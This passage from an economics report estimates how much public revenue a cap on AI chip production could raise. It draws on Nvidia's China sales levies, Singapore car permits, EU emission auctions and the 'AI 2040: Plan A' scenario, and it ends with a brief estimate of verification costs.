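A permit auction can also raise little money if there are too few bidders. *How (Not) to Run Auctions* (Klemperer 2001) compares the auctions that European governments held in 2000 and 2001 for very similar third-generation mobile licenses. The British auction, which Klemperer helped design, raised 650 euros per person, and the Swiss auction raised 20. In the week before the Swiss sale, the field shrank from nine bidders to four, largely because the government allowed rivals to bid jointly. That left one license for each bidder, so they paid little more than the minimum price,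 which the government had set far too low. The government tried to change the rules, but the bidders successfully argued that it was legally bound by the original ones.

Chip permits would be more vulnerable in one way, because bidders could divide them. Suppose two cloud companies each want all 20 permits and value each permit at 60. If all winners pay the same price, equal to the highest losing bid, each company can bid 60 for each of ten permits and nothing for any more. The highest losing bid is then zero, so both get ten permits for free. Neither gains by trying for an eleventh, because it would have to outbid the other's 60 and then pay 60 for every permit it won.

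Ausubel, Cramton and colleagues analyzed this behavior, called demand reduction, in *Demand Reduction and Inefficiency in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014). They found that charging each winner its own bid often raises more revenue than a uniform price when the bidders are similar, although neither method is always better. They cite experiments with sports cards in which demand reduction lessened with more bidders but did not disappear. *Demand reduction in multi-unit auctions with varying number of bidders and units* (2014) also found that adding bidders or units significantly lessened demand reduction.

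The largest US buyers of AI chips are five cloud companies, few enough that demand reduction is a serious risk. Governments could admit AI developers and smaller cloud companies as bidders, and forbid joint bids between large buyers. Klemperer also recommends sealed bids, which give weaker bidders a chance of winning and make it harder for companies to signal to each other. The most direct protection is a high minimum price, along with a right to cancel the sale if too few bidders appear.

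### The reward for innovation

So far the seller has had no research costs. A levy that takes almost all the profit from an existing chip may not reduce its production at all, but companies designing the next chip would expect to face the same levy. Suppose a new design costs 300 to develop and has a 50 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, it earns 1,200 under the cap. Without a levy, the project is worthwhile because its expected profit after research costs is 300. With a 90 percent levy on successful chips, the company would expect to keep only 60, far less than the 300 it has to spend. With a 50 percent levy, it would just break even, and it would abandon a similar design with a 40 percent chance of success.

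Governments could avoid this by refunding research costs, including the cost of failed designs, at the same rate as the levy. At a rate of 90 percent, the company would risk 30 of its own money for an expected return of 60. The design with a 40 percent chance would also go ahead, with an expected return of 48. The public would in effect own 90 percent of each project. Governments would have to pay cash to companies that had no profits, and companies would have to trust that the refunds would continue.

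Public shareholding could have a similar effect, because a shareholder bears losses as well as gains. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. A one-time tax would not directly change how many chips a company makes, but companies would invest less if they expected another.

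Lost innovation might matter less if the cap limited total computing power rather than the number of chips, because faster chips would then not increase the computing power that companies could legally produce. They could still save electricity and materials. Any damage would take years to appear, since companies would keep selling finished designs, so early revenue could look healthy even if the levy was too high.

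### Which instrument collects the most

Auctioning permits to buyers works best when several suppliers have spare capacity and many buyers bid. A levy per chip suits a market with competing sellers but few bidders, and it also covers chips that companies make for themselves. If one seller dominates, a percentage levy can take more than a levy per chip, if tax authorities can observe genuine prices. A profit levy can take the most from a dominant seller if it covers the whole supply chain and refunds research costs. Selling permits to the seller as a block works only if the government knows roughly what they are worth and is prepared for the seller to refuse its offer.

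The AI chip market of 2026 has a dominant designer and a few large buyers, so a permit auction without a minimum price would be risky. A minimum price makes the auction work partly like a levy. In the monopoly example, a minimum of 40 per permit would force the seller to charge no more than 40 for the chip itself, and the auction would raise 800. If competition turned out to be strong, bids would rise toward 60 and the auction would raise up to 1,200. In the monopoly case, a 50 percent levy on the seller's remaining profit of 400 would add 200, bringing the total to 1,000. The seller would have much less incentive to waste money than under a 90 percent levy.

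If accelerator prices doubled, the highest safe minimum price would be between about $85,000 and $141,000 per permit. A minimum set too high would lead sellers to make fewer chips than the cap allowed. The minimum would also need regular revision. Growiec and colleagues expect computing hardware and robots to receive a growing share of all income once AI can replace human work, because hardware and robots would be the slowest input to expand. If so, a minimum fixed in dollars would protect less of the rent each year.

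## The record of real levies and quota auctions

The US government has tried to charge for AI accelerators by taking a share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China. Its first attempt raised nothing, and its second probably raised less than $1 billion. Singapore has raised far more from car permits, as has the European Union from emission allowances.

These schemes are easiest to compare by their capture rate, which is public receipts as a share of the total existing and scarcity rent on the goods sold. Nearly all of this rent is scarcity rent in markets with many competing sellers, such as clothing, but the existing rent is also large in the chip market.

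### The US share of chip sales to China

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, to sell in China under US export rules. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter to April 27, 2025. In April, the US government began to require a license for H20 exports, which stopped the trade. In August, President Trump offered to allow sales again if Nvidia gave the US government 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China and AMD did the same for its MI308 chip. Analysts knew of little precedent for such a levy, according to Digital Watch's *Nvidia and AMD to pay 15% share of China AI chip revenue*.

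Nvidia said at the time that H20 sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter, which would have made the government's 15 percent share $750 million. Actual sales were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, so the share would have been $7.5 million. The Chinese government had urged local companies not to use the H20 (Capital Brief, 2025), and Chinese chip makers were becoming stronger competitors.

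The government did not collect even the $7.5 million. Officials had expressed an "expectation" of payment but had published no regulation requiring it (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told two congressional committees in December 2026 that the company had paid nothing, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026). Bardella (2026), citing the transcript in *THE AGENDA*, reported that Nvidia maintained that the Export Control Reform Act and the Constitution both prohibit export fees. The Constitution does forbid taxes on goods exported from any state.

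In late 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent of the sales. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, testified that Trump had started at 50 percent and Huang had suggested 15 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Teter added that Huang had told Trump a 25 percent fee would make sales unviable. Nvidia later sold billions of dollars' worth of chips at that rate, so governments should be skeptical when companies say how large a levy they can bear.

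The legal form also changed, to an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the export licenses require an inspection in the United States before Nvidia can ship the chips to China. Bringing them into the United States triggers a 25 percent tariff, as Nvidia explained in its report for the quarter to July 2026. Using an import tariff avoids the ban on export taxes, at least in form, and customs officers can collect the money at the border. It would not work for chips made in the United States.

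**How much the tariff raised.** Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, about 2 percent of its data-center revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25 percent tariff on the full amount would raise $600 million. In the previous quarter, these sales were less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion in data-center revenue, so the tariff would have raised at most another $225 million. Earlier sales were negligible. A US commerce official said in July that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

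These figures suggest a total of no more than about $825 million. The total would be lower if Nvidia declared a lower value at the US border than its customers eventually paid, and higher if it had paid the tariff on chips it had not yet sold. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. But Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales, because $2.4 billion divided by 600,000 is only $4,000 a chip.

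The US government approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to China, far more than were sold. Ten Chinese companies had permission to buy, and several had each received about 10,000 chips by November. If all ten had received that many, the price would have been about $24,000 a chip. At that price, a 25 percent tariff on every licensed chip would have raised about $3.5 billion, more than four times the estimated maximum.

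Beijing caused most of the difference. It let in the first deliveries only in August, case by case, and required companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). The tariff also did not apply to the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented in foreign data centers. Critics put China-linked demand at up to 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Twenty percent would be about $23 billion in the October quarter, nearly ten times the licensed sales.

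The licensed trade has since stopped. Colette Kress, now Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Nvidia's revenue forecast of $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027 includes no data-center computing sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). So the levy appears to be raising nothing as of December 2026. Huang told the committees that the Chinese market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year. A 25 percent share of that would be $25 billion a year, but only if both governments allowed the sales.

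If the H200 had Nvidia's usual gross margin of 75 percent before the tariff, the charge of 25 percent of the price took a third of the gross profit on each chip sold. But the tariff captured only about 8 percent of the profit on all the chips that Washington licensed. Nvidia said it could not pass any of the tariff on to customers. This fits the theory that a levy comes out of the seller's rent when the seller already charges the most that buyers will pay, but the evidence is weak because Chinese buyers had a domestic alternative and a government that wanted them to use it.

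This case involves the same dominant seller as a global cap would, so in that respect it is more relevant than any of the older schemes. However, the US government was charging for access to one country's market, and China could refuse the chips. Chinese buyers would have less reason to refuse them under a global cap that included China, and a charge at the factory would also cover chips bound for data centers abroad.

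### Singapore's car permits

Since 1990, anyone registering a new car in Singapore has needed a Certificate of Entitlement, a permit that normally lasts ten years. The government sets the number of permits and auctions them twice a month in separate categories for smaller and larger cars. All winners in a category pay the same price, just above the highest losing bid. Dealers do most of the bidding on behalf of their customers.

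In Singapore, permits for larger cars reached about S$150,000 in October 2023, and permits for smaller cars regularly sold for more than S$100,000 in the second half of 2025. A S$100,000 permit costs four times as much as a small car with an import value of S$25,000. The auctions raised roughly S$6 billion in the 2024 financial year. The government also charges a registration tax of at least 100 percent of the car's import value, so it combines a levy with an auction.

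Singapore probably captures 90 percent or more of the scarcity rent. Car makers can do little to capture it by raising prices, because they compete with each other and independent importers can buy the same models abroad. Dealers may keep some of it when they sell a car and permit as a package and the permit costs less than they had allowed for. Buyers who would have paid more than the auction price also keep the difference, as they do in any market with a single price.

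A high capture rate has not made the revenue stable. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, demand for small cars fell so far that the quota barely restricted anyone, and permits for them sold for S$2. Permits for AI chips could lose value in the same way if investors stopped funding data centers or an agreement banned large training runs.

Singapore's car market resembles the chip market in that buyers value the product far above its production cost. But Singapore has many car sellers and a tiny share of world demand, so no car maker could capture the value of the permits the way Nvidia might.

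### Emission allowances in the European Union

The EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, limits greenhouse gas emissions from power stations, factories and some transport. Companies need an allowance for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit and can trade allowances. At first, governments gave nearly all of them away. A year's supply was about two billion allowances, which at a price of €20 were worth €40 billion.

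Power companies still raised their prices, charging consumers for scarce allowances they had received for free, and kept the money. A company with a free allowance can use it to generate electricity or sell it for €20, so using it costs the company €20. *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60 and 100 percent of this cost.

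From 2013, most power companies had to buy their allowances. The EU planned to auction about 57 percent of all allowances between 2013 and 2020, while manufacturers still got many for free. Allowances are identical and easy to resell, so auctions generally bring in close to the market price. Governments therefore captured a share of the rent close to the share of allowances they sold, which rose from almost nothing in 2005 to a little over half.

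Governments let manufacturers keep free allowances partly because they feared that companies would otherwise move production to countries without a carbon price. In 2026 the EU began phasing out these allowances for steel, cement and several other products, while phasing in a charge on the emissions from making imported goods. It is due to finish in 2034. Companies would have less opportunity to move under a global chip cap, but cloud companies and chip makers could still demand free permits in return for their support.

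Prices moved even more than the auctioned share. Allowances cost about €30 in April 2006, then lost half their value within days when official figures showed that companies had emitted less than the cap allowed. By the end of 2007 they were nearly worthless, since companies could not save them for the next period. The price fell below €3 for a time in 2013, passed €100 in February 2023 and was close to €50 a year later. Auction receipts rose from €3.6 billion in 2013 to €43.6 billion in 2023, even though governments were selling fewer allowances.

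The EU case is a poor guide to dominant sellers because companies can use an emission allowance without buying a product from a private supplier. It is better evidence of how many permits governments may have to give away.

### Hong Kong's textile quotas

From 1974 to 1994, the Multi-Fibre Arrangement allowed rich countries to limit imports of textiles and clothing from individual developing countries. Hong Kong's government divided its quota among local exporters, mostly according to how much they had exported before. Companies could sell their quotas or transfer them temporarily, so they had a market price. The government gave the quotas away, so its only revenue from them was ordinary tax on the resulting profits.

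US importers seem to have kept part of the rent from quotas on Hong Kong clothing, although economists had usually assumed that exporters received all of it. In *Rent Sharing in the Multi-Fibre Arrangement*, Krishna, Erzan and Tan (1994) added the quota price, tariff and transport cost to the price of Hong Kong clothing and compared the total with the price of similar clothing made in the United States. The two should have been about equal if exporters had captured all the rent, but the American price was generally higher.

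Differences in quality could explain some of this gap, because shirts from different countries are seldom identical. But importers plausibly had bargaining power. Large American retailers placed big orders, and a Hong Kong exporter that left its quota unused risked losing it. An exporter might therefore have accepted a price that left the retailer with part of the gain.

A quota's market price can therefore understate the total rent. The same could happen with AI chips if a few cloud companies negotiated low prices from sellers who held the permits. The comparison is otherwise limited, because Hong Kong had thousands of small clothing manufacturers and Nvidia has only a few serious competitors. The treasury captured almost none of the rent because of how the government distributed the quotas, so its share is weak evidence of what an auction would have raised.

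### Forecasts and actual receipts

In the 1980s, the United States considered auctioning its import quotas for goods such as clothing, steel and sugar. *Auction Quotas and United States Trade Policy* (Bergsten, Elliott and colleagues, 1987) estimated that this could raise roughly $5 billion a year. The estimate depended on how far the quotas had raised US prices, because importers would in principle bid up to the amount of that increase for a permit.

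The government never held the auctions, so the forecast can't be checked against actual receipts. Krishna's result for a single foreign supplier is a reason to think the forecast was too high, but much of the restricted trade was in clothing, which came from many suppliers. If American importers already kept part of the rent, as the Hong Kong study suggests, an auction would have taken money from them as well as from foreign exporters, and they would have had reason to oppose it.

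Where forecasts and receipts both exist, the forecasts were too high:

| Scheme | Forecast or potential receipts | Actual receipts |
|---|---|---|
| 15% share of H20 sales, one quarter in 2025 | up to $750 million | none |
| 25% tariff on H200s licensed for China | about $3.5 billion | probably at most $825 million |
| EU allowance auctions, 2020 | up to €50 billion | less than €20 billion |

The first two rows apply the charge's rate to Nvidia's sales forecast and to the number of licensed chips. The EU figure comes from the European Commission, which suggested in 2008 that auctions might raise as much as €50 billion a year by 2020. A recession then reduced emissions, and companies used cheap credits from projects outside the EU. Receipts came close to the Commission's figure only in 2023.

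In all three cases, domestic demand or a foreign government's decision mattered more than the rate of the charge. A forecast for a chip cap would have similar weaknesses, because it depends on demand several years ahead and on the cooperation of China, Taiwan and South Korea. The forecast could also be too low, since AI revenue has recently grown faster than most forecasters expected.

### A capture rate for AI chips

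The historical schemes range from zero to about 90 percent, which is too wide to be useful on its own. A better estimate for AI chips starts with the limits that Nvidia's market power places on a levy, then allows for free permits and evasion.

If a cap halved output and doubled the price of an accelerator to $226,000, Nvidia would earn $197,500 above the cost of making each one. Part of that would cover Nvidia's operating expenses and a normal return on capital, which together come to roughly $60 billion a year. Nvidia's data-center revenue is equivalent to selling 3.8 million accelerators at $113,000 each, so these costs come to about $16,000 per accelerator. At half the output, they would be about $32,000, leaving rent of about $165,000 per accelerator.

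The highest levy that would not push Nvidia's output below the cap was about $85,000 to $141,000, or 51 to 85 percent of the rent, depending on how strongly its rivals compete. TSMC and the memory makers would also earn some rent, but too little to change these percentages much.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rent that a levy or minimum permit price can take | 51% | 68% | 85% |
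| Share of chips that pay the full charge | 57% | 80% | 90% |
| Share of the money due that governments collect | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| Capture rate, rounded | 25% | 50% | 75% |

The low figure in the second row is the EU's planned auction share from 2013. The central and high figures assume governments give away fewer permits because companies cannot escape a global cap by moving abroad. The third row is a judgment about smuggling, undeclared chips and disputes over payment. It assumes inspectors can count nearly all new accelerators. It would be too optimistic for a percentage levy that relied on companies to value the chips they keep.

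A capture rate of 25 to 75 percent, with a central value of 50 percent, is therefore reasonable for a cap with a working charge on most new chips. The H200 tariff took about a third of the gross profit on each chip sold, which is within this range even though the US government did not try to find the highest possible rate. Singapore's result is above the range because its car sellers have so little market power.

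The range is for gross receipts, before subtracting any company tax lost because of the charge. It excludes cases where the charge fails entirely, as the 15 percent share did, or where governments give away all the permits. The lower half of the range is safer for the first year, because existing supply contracts might not allow for the charge and companies could challenge it in court. The EU took eight years to go from selling almost none of its allowances to selling more than half.

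## Calculating the revenue under different caps

Public revenue is the capture rate times the rent. To find the rent under a particular cap, the calculation below starts from Nvidia's sales in autumn 2026 and treats the cap as a limit on computing power, set as a share of the baseline.

### New scarcity rent

Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-center products in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Multiplying by four gives a baseline annual revenue, R, of about $430 billion. R includes the networking equipment and central processors that Nvidia sells with its accelerators, as did the earlier estimate of $113,000 per accelerator. Nvidia's total revenue grew 20 percent in that quarter, so R will soon be too low.

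At the old price, a share q of baseline output would cost buyers R × q. The cap multiplies the price by q^(−1/ε), so they pay R × q × q^(−1/ε) instead. The difference is the new scarcity rent:

R × q × (q^(−1/ε) − 1)

If a cap halves output and the elasticity is 1, the revenue is $430 billion × 0.5 × (2 − 1), or $215 billion a year.

| New scarcity rent per year, R = $430 billion | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
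|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 90% of baseline | $91 billion | $43 billion | $21 billion |
| Cap at 50% of baseline | $645 billion | $215 billion | $89 billion |

The evidence on demand supports an elasticity of 0.5 to 1.0 in a cap's first year. The last column is a pessimistic test because it uses an elasticity of 2, which is above even the long-run range. Revenue in that column is lower than in the first by $70 billion under the mild cap and $556 billion under the halving.

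### Adding the existing margin

A levy or auction could also take part of the existing margin on the chips that remain legal. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8 percent, so this margin totals 0.748 × R × q. Nvidia needs about $60 billion a year of it to cover operating expenses and a normal return on its capital, however many chips it sells.

| Per year, R = $430 billion | Cap at 90% | Cap at 50% |
|---|---|---|
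| Existing margin on capped output | $289 billion | $161 billion |
| Operating expenses and normal return | −$60 billion | −$60 billion |
| Total rent with new scarcity rent, ε = 0.5 | $320 billion | $746 billion |
| Total rent with new scarcity rent, ε = 1 | $272 billion | $316 billion |
| Total rent with new scarcity rent, ε = 2 | $250 billion | $190 billion |

Without any cap, the same method gives a rent of $262 billion. If the elasticity is 1, a cap at 90 percent therefore adds only about $10 billion. Nearly everything a government collected under such a cap would be profit it could have taxed without the cap.

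A halving increases the total rent if the elasticity is below about 1.24 and reduces it if the elasticity is higher. The central estimate for a cap that has lasted three years is 1.2, so a lasting halving might leave the government taxing about the same total rent, although more of it would come from buyers.

These figures exclude the $32 billion to $85 billion in rent that TSMC and the HBM makers earn each year without a cap, because a cap would probably shrink the HBM makers' part of it.

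### From rent to net revenue

If Nvidia's rivals sold their chips at Nvidia's prices, they would bring in up to $287 billion a year, though their real sales are almost certainly lower. The low case counts none of that amount, which gives a baseline of $430 billion. The central case counts about a quarter, which gives $500 billion, and the high case counts half, which gives $575 billion.

**Evasion and uncapped hardware.** The capture range of 25 to 75 percent already allows for losses from smuggled chips and unpaid charges, so subtracting these losses again would count them twice. They may be small under a well-inspected deal. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare to each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips,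 partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both figures assume the United States and China cooperate. Without cooperation, Growiec and colleagues expect technology companies to avoid taxes on computing hardware through tax havens and transfers between subsidiaries.

The capture range does not account for the effect of uncapped hardware, such as gaming GPUs, on the price of capped chips. If a cap halves computing power and uncapped hardware replaces a tenth of the loss, buyers have 55 percent of the baseline instead of 50. With an elasticity of 0.7, the price then rises to 2.3 times its baseline instead of 2.7 times. No data exist on how much buyers would switch, so the replacement rates of 20, 10 and 4 percent below are guesses.

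A levy would reduce corporate tax receipts, because the company that pays it has less taxable profit. It makes little difference whether the chip maker or the cloud company bears the cost, since either could normally deduct it. When the US Joint Committee on Taxation and Congressional Budget Office estimate the revenue from a new excise tax, their standard correction for such losses is to subtract roughly a quarter of the gross receipts. They reason that a dollar paid in excise tax can no longer go to profits or wages, so receipts from income and payroll taxes fall.

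A chip levy would reduce profits much more than wages, so the loss could be smaller than the scorers' 25 percent of receipts. Nvidia's own tax rate suggests a minimum of about 17 percent. The low-revenue case uses 25 percent, and the central case uses 20 percent.

| First year of a cap at 50% of baseline, late-2026 sales rate | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline revenue, all makers | $430 billion | $500 billion | $575 billion |
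| Elasticity | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Missing computing power replaced | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| New scarcity rent | $143 billion | $337 billion | $776 billion |
| Existing margin on capped output | $161 billion | $187 billion | $215 billion |
| Operating expenses and normal return | −$60 billion | −$70 billion | −$80 billion |
| Total rent | $244 billion | $454 billion | $911 billion |
| Capture rate | 25% | 50% | 75% |
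| Gross receipts | $61 billion | $227 billion | $683 billion |
| Lost corporate tax | −$15 billion | −$45 billion | −$116 billion |
| **Net revenue** | **$46 billion** | **$182 billion** | **$567 billion** |

With the same inputs, a cap at 90 percent of baseline would raise about $50 billion in the low case, $130 billion in the central case and $265 billion in the high case. Cutting output five times as deeply would raise only about 40 percent more in the central case, and slightly less than the 90 percent cap in the low case. A government interested only in revenue would have little reason to choose the deeper cut.

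The low and high totals are unlikely because they assume that every input turns out badly or that every input turns out well. The high total, $567 billion, also requires buyers to spend about $1.06 trillion a year on half as many chips. The five largest US cloud companies planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, including their buildings and power systems, so the high total is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

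A cap would also reduce corporate tax revenue, with or without a levy, because companies would make fewer chips. In the central case, sellers lose $187 billion of margin on the half of output that the cap removes, which at a 17 percent tax rate is $32 billion in tax. Sellers would pay more tax on any scarcity rent they kept, but buyers' taxable profits would fall by the same amount, so the two effects roughly cancel out. Subtracting the lost tax would reduce revenue to $150 billion in the central case and to less than $20 billion in the low case.

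These losses would fall mainly on the United States, where Nvidia pays most of its tax. If an international body collected the levy, Congress would give up tens of billions of dollars a year in ordinary tax revenue and might ask for that money back before the levy funded anything else.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

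| Input | Values | Net revenue from a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | 25% to 75% | $91 billion to $273 billion |
| Elasticity | 1.0 to 0.5 | $129 billion to $277 billion |
| Baseline revenue | $430 billion to $575 billion | $156 billion to $209 billion |
| Missing computing power replaced | 20% to 4% | $154 billion to $201 billion |
| Lost corporate tax | 25% to 17% | $170 billion to $189 billion |

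The capture rate affects revenue more than any other input until the cut reaches about 60 percent, when elasticity becomes the most important. Elasticity has the larger effect on scarcity rent, but the capture rate also applies to the existing margin, which depends much less on how buyers respond. At a cap of 90 percent, changing the elasticity from 1.0 to 0.5 adds only about $20 billion.

Governments can influence the capture rate because they decide how many permits to give away and what minimum price to set. They have little control over elasticity, and would learn its value only after the cap took effect.

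**Shortages before the cap.** All the totals assume the price in late 2026 balanced supply and demand. If demand exceeded Nvidia's supply by 18 percent, as its August comments implied, and the shortage persisted, the central estimate of revenue from a halving would be about $243 billion instead of $182 billion. The true effect is probably smaller, since customers may have exaggerated their needs.

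**Growth.** Nvidia's forecast of 75 percent growth in fiscal 2028 implies data-center revenue of about $690 billion, if data centers keep their 93 percent share of its sales. This is 1.6 times R, rather than 1.75 times, because the forecast measures growth from the whole of fiscal 2027, while R is based on autumn 2026, when sales were already above that year's average.

If the other makers' sales and all fixed costs also rose 1.6-fold, so would every total. Capping output at half the baseline would then raise roughly $75 billion, $290 billion or $905 billion in fiscal 2028. With baseline output of computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, manufacturers could still make slightly more under that cap than they were making in the autumn of 2026.

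### A three-year freeze

If governments instead froze output at the late-2026 rate for three years, the revenue would depend on two kinds of growth. Growth in the output of computing power determines how restrictive the freeze is, and growth in baseline revenue determines how much buyers would have spent without it.

At recent rates, output grows 2.5-fold a year and the price of a unit of computing power falls 30 percent, so revenue grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.7 = 1.75, which matches Nvidia's forecast of 75 percent growth. Few industries keep growing that fast for three years, so the table includes a second path in which baseline revenue levels off after the first year. Output then grows about 43 percent a year, just enough to offset falling prices.

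Each row describes the middle of a year and starts from the central baseline of $500 billion. The elasticity rises from 0.7 to 1.0 and then 1.2 as buyers adapt. The other inputs keep their central values, and production costs fall at the same rate as baseline prices.

| Year of the freeze | Output as a share of baseline | Price compared with late 2026 | Net revenue per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63% | 1.5× | $227 billion |
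| Second, growth continues | 25% | 1.8× | $300 billion |
| Second, revenue levels off | 33% | 1.5× | $234 billion |
| Third, growth continues | 10% | 1.6× | $277 billion |
| Third, revenue levels off | 23% | 1.1× | $168 billion |

Over three years, the freeze would raise about $800 billion if growth continued and $630 billion if it didn't. The price increases look modest for a fall in q to 10 percent because they are measured against late 2026 prices, and without a freeze prices would have dropped a long way by the third year. The result does not require buyers to spend more than they would have without the freeze. In the second year of continued growth, they would spend about $900 billion on capped chips, compared with $1.16 trillion without the freeze.

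Revenue falls in the third year on both paths, even though the freeze becomes more restrictive. Buyers have had time to adapt, and the profit that sellers would have earned on each unit of computing power without a freeze has shrunk. A budget that assumed steadily rising revenue would run short. If demand collapsed and companies wanted to make fewer chips than the freeze allowed, there would be no scarcity rent. Prices for Singapore's car permits collapsed in a similar way when one sold for S$2.

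### The permit auctions in "AI 2040: Plan A"

Published proposals for compute permits have different purposes, and some would raise very different amounts of money. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) suggests risk-weighted permits that would reward developers for safety work and independent evaluations. Auction revenue could pay for AI infrastructure and audit capacity in emerging economies.

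The most detailed scenario with permit revenue is "AI 2040: Plan A," which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the project puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Two of the project's researchers, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, explained the permits on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity*. In the scenario, countries agree in 2032 on a global limit on the production of AI chips and robots. Each country auctions its share of the permits, which companies can then trade.

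The US government pays most of its permit revenue to its citizens as a dividend. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each* puts the dividend at $45,000 per adult in 2032, $1 million in 2035 and $10 million in 2040. Astral Codex Ten puts it at $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation. Dean said about 70 percent of US permit revenue would fund the dividend. At that share, paying $1 million to each of roughly 270 million American adults would require about $390 trillion a year in permit revenue, more than three times the world's current annual output.

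By comparison, if the United States received all $182 billion in the central estimate for a halving, it could pay each adult about $670.

Most of the gap comes from assumed economic growth. In the scenario, AI systems run robots that build more robots and chips, and the US economy grows by more than 80 percent a year from 2033. World output rises roughly 200-fold during the 2030s. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls this growth too high and gives a guess of 30 to 60 percent a year under the weaker restrictions its author expects. The estimates for a chip cap use sales and demand from 2026, when AI could do far less of the economy's work.

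The permits also cover robots. The review quotes a US limit for 2032 of 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, with robot permits costing about $200,000 each. Selling permits for all 80 million robots that year would raise $16 trillion. If 70 percent of permit revenue went to the dividend, a dividend of $45,000 would require about $17 trillion in permit revenue. Robots could therefore provide most of the early revenue, and a cap on AI chips alone would collect none of the money from robot permits. The reviewer thinks $200,000 is too low given the scenario's other assumptions, so the revenue could be even larger if those assumptions held.

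Plan A's limit would hardly restrict the 2026 chip market. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which is connected with the same project and came earlier, projected that worldwide computing power would equal 100 million H100s by December 2027 and grow 2.25-fold a year. Five more years at that rate would bring the worldwide total to the equivalent of 5.8 billion H100s, only slightly more than Plan A's limit for the United States alone. Larsen and Dean agreed that the scenario does not depend on changing the current growth rate. At that rate, chip permits would be worth little.

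The permits become valuable because the researchers expect growth to accelerate. Larsen estimated that the number of robots would double every one to 12 months without a limit, and the limit quoted in the review is fourfold growth a year. Doubling every four months would mean eightfold growth in a year, so the limit would halve the number of robots relative to the baseline. If the number doubled only every 12 months, the limit would have no effect. If it doubled every month, q would be about 0.001 after a year, far outside the range where a constant elasticity is meaningful.

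Plan A probably also allows a higher capture rate. Dean expected about 90 percent of chip-making capacity to be less than two years old soon after robots took over production, which would weaken Nvidia's and TSMC's advantages. An auction could then collect nearly all the scarcity rent, compared with the central rate of 50 percent for today's market. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* says the scenario's permits capture a large share of the surplus from AI, which includes much more than the profit on hardware.

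### Allowance prices in "AI Cap-and-Trade"

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a limit on running AI models for customers, to reduce emissions and help smaller companies compete. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi think limiting all AI computing would harm research too much. The proposal would not limit chip production.

Bornstein and Bedi propose that governments give the allowances away, partly because they fear that AI companies would move abroad if they had to buy them. Each company would receive allowances in proportion to its computing use, multiplied by an efficiency benchmark. Efficient companies could sell their surplus to inefficient ones. The sellers would keep that money, and the public would receive only penalties from companies that exceeded their allowances. The capture rate would therefore be almost zero, so even a high allowance price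 would raise almost no public revenue.

The allowance price in the paper, called b, has no dollar value. It is a parameter in a model where a company chooses how much computing x to use, given a running cost of a per unit. Better AI performance is worth −x^(−k) to the company, so each extra unit of computing helps less than the one before. The company's best choice is

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

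This equation implies an elasticity of 1/(k + 1) with respect to the total cost of computing, a + b. That is always below 1, because k is positive. Solving for the allowance price that would reduce computing to a share q of its original level gives

b = a × (q^(−1/ε) − 1)

The expression in brackets is the same as in the formula for scarcity rent. If k is 1, the elasticity is 0.5, and an allowance would have to cost three times the running cost to halve computing use.

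The prices are not comparable despite this similarity. In the model, a covers electricity, cooling and other infrastructure costs, while the scarcity-rent formula starts from the market price of a chip, most of which is profit. Bornstein and Bedi also set b themselves, at 0.01 in one simulation and at the square root of a in another. A company's computing use in the model depends on b but not on how many allowances it receives, and total purchases need not equal total sales. The paper shows that a positive allowance price reduces computing, but its model cannot be used to predict the price under a particular cap.

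## What verifying the cap would cost

Inspectors could verify a cap by counting the accelerators that leave a few dozen factories and checking that no others turn up in data centers. That would cost governments roughly $0.7 billion a year. If the agreement also restricted how owners use their chips, as both draft treaties do, the inspectorate would need roughly $8 billion a year, and companies might spend a similar amount. Researchers have described verification methods in detail but seldom estimated their cost, so these totals depend mostly on assumptions about staff and equipment.

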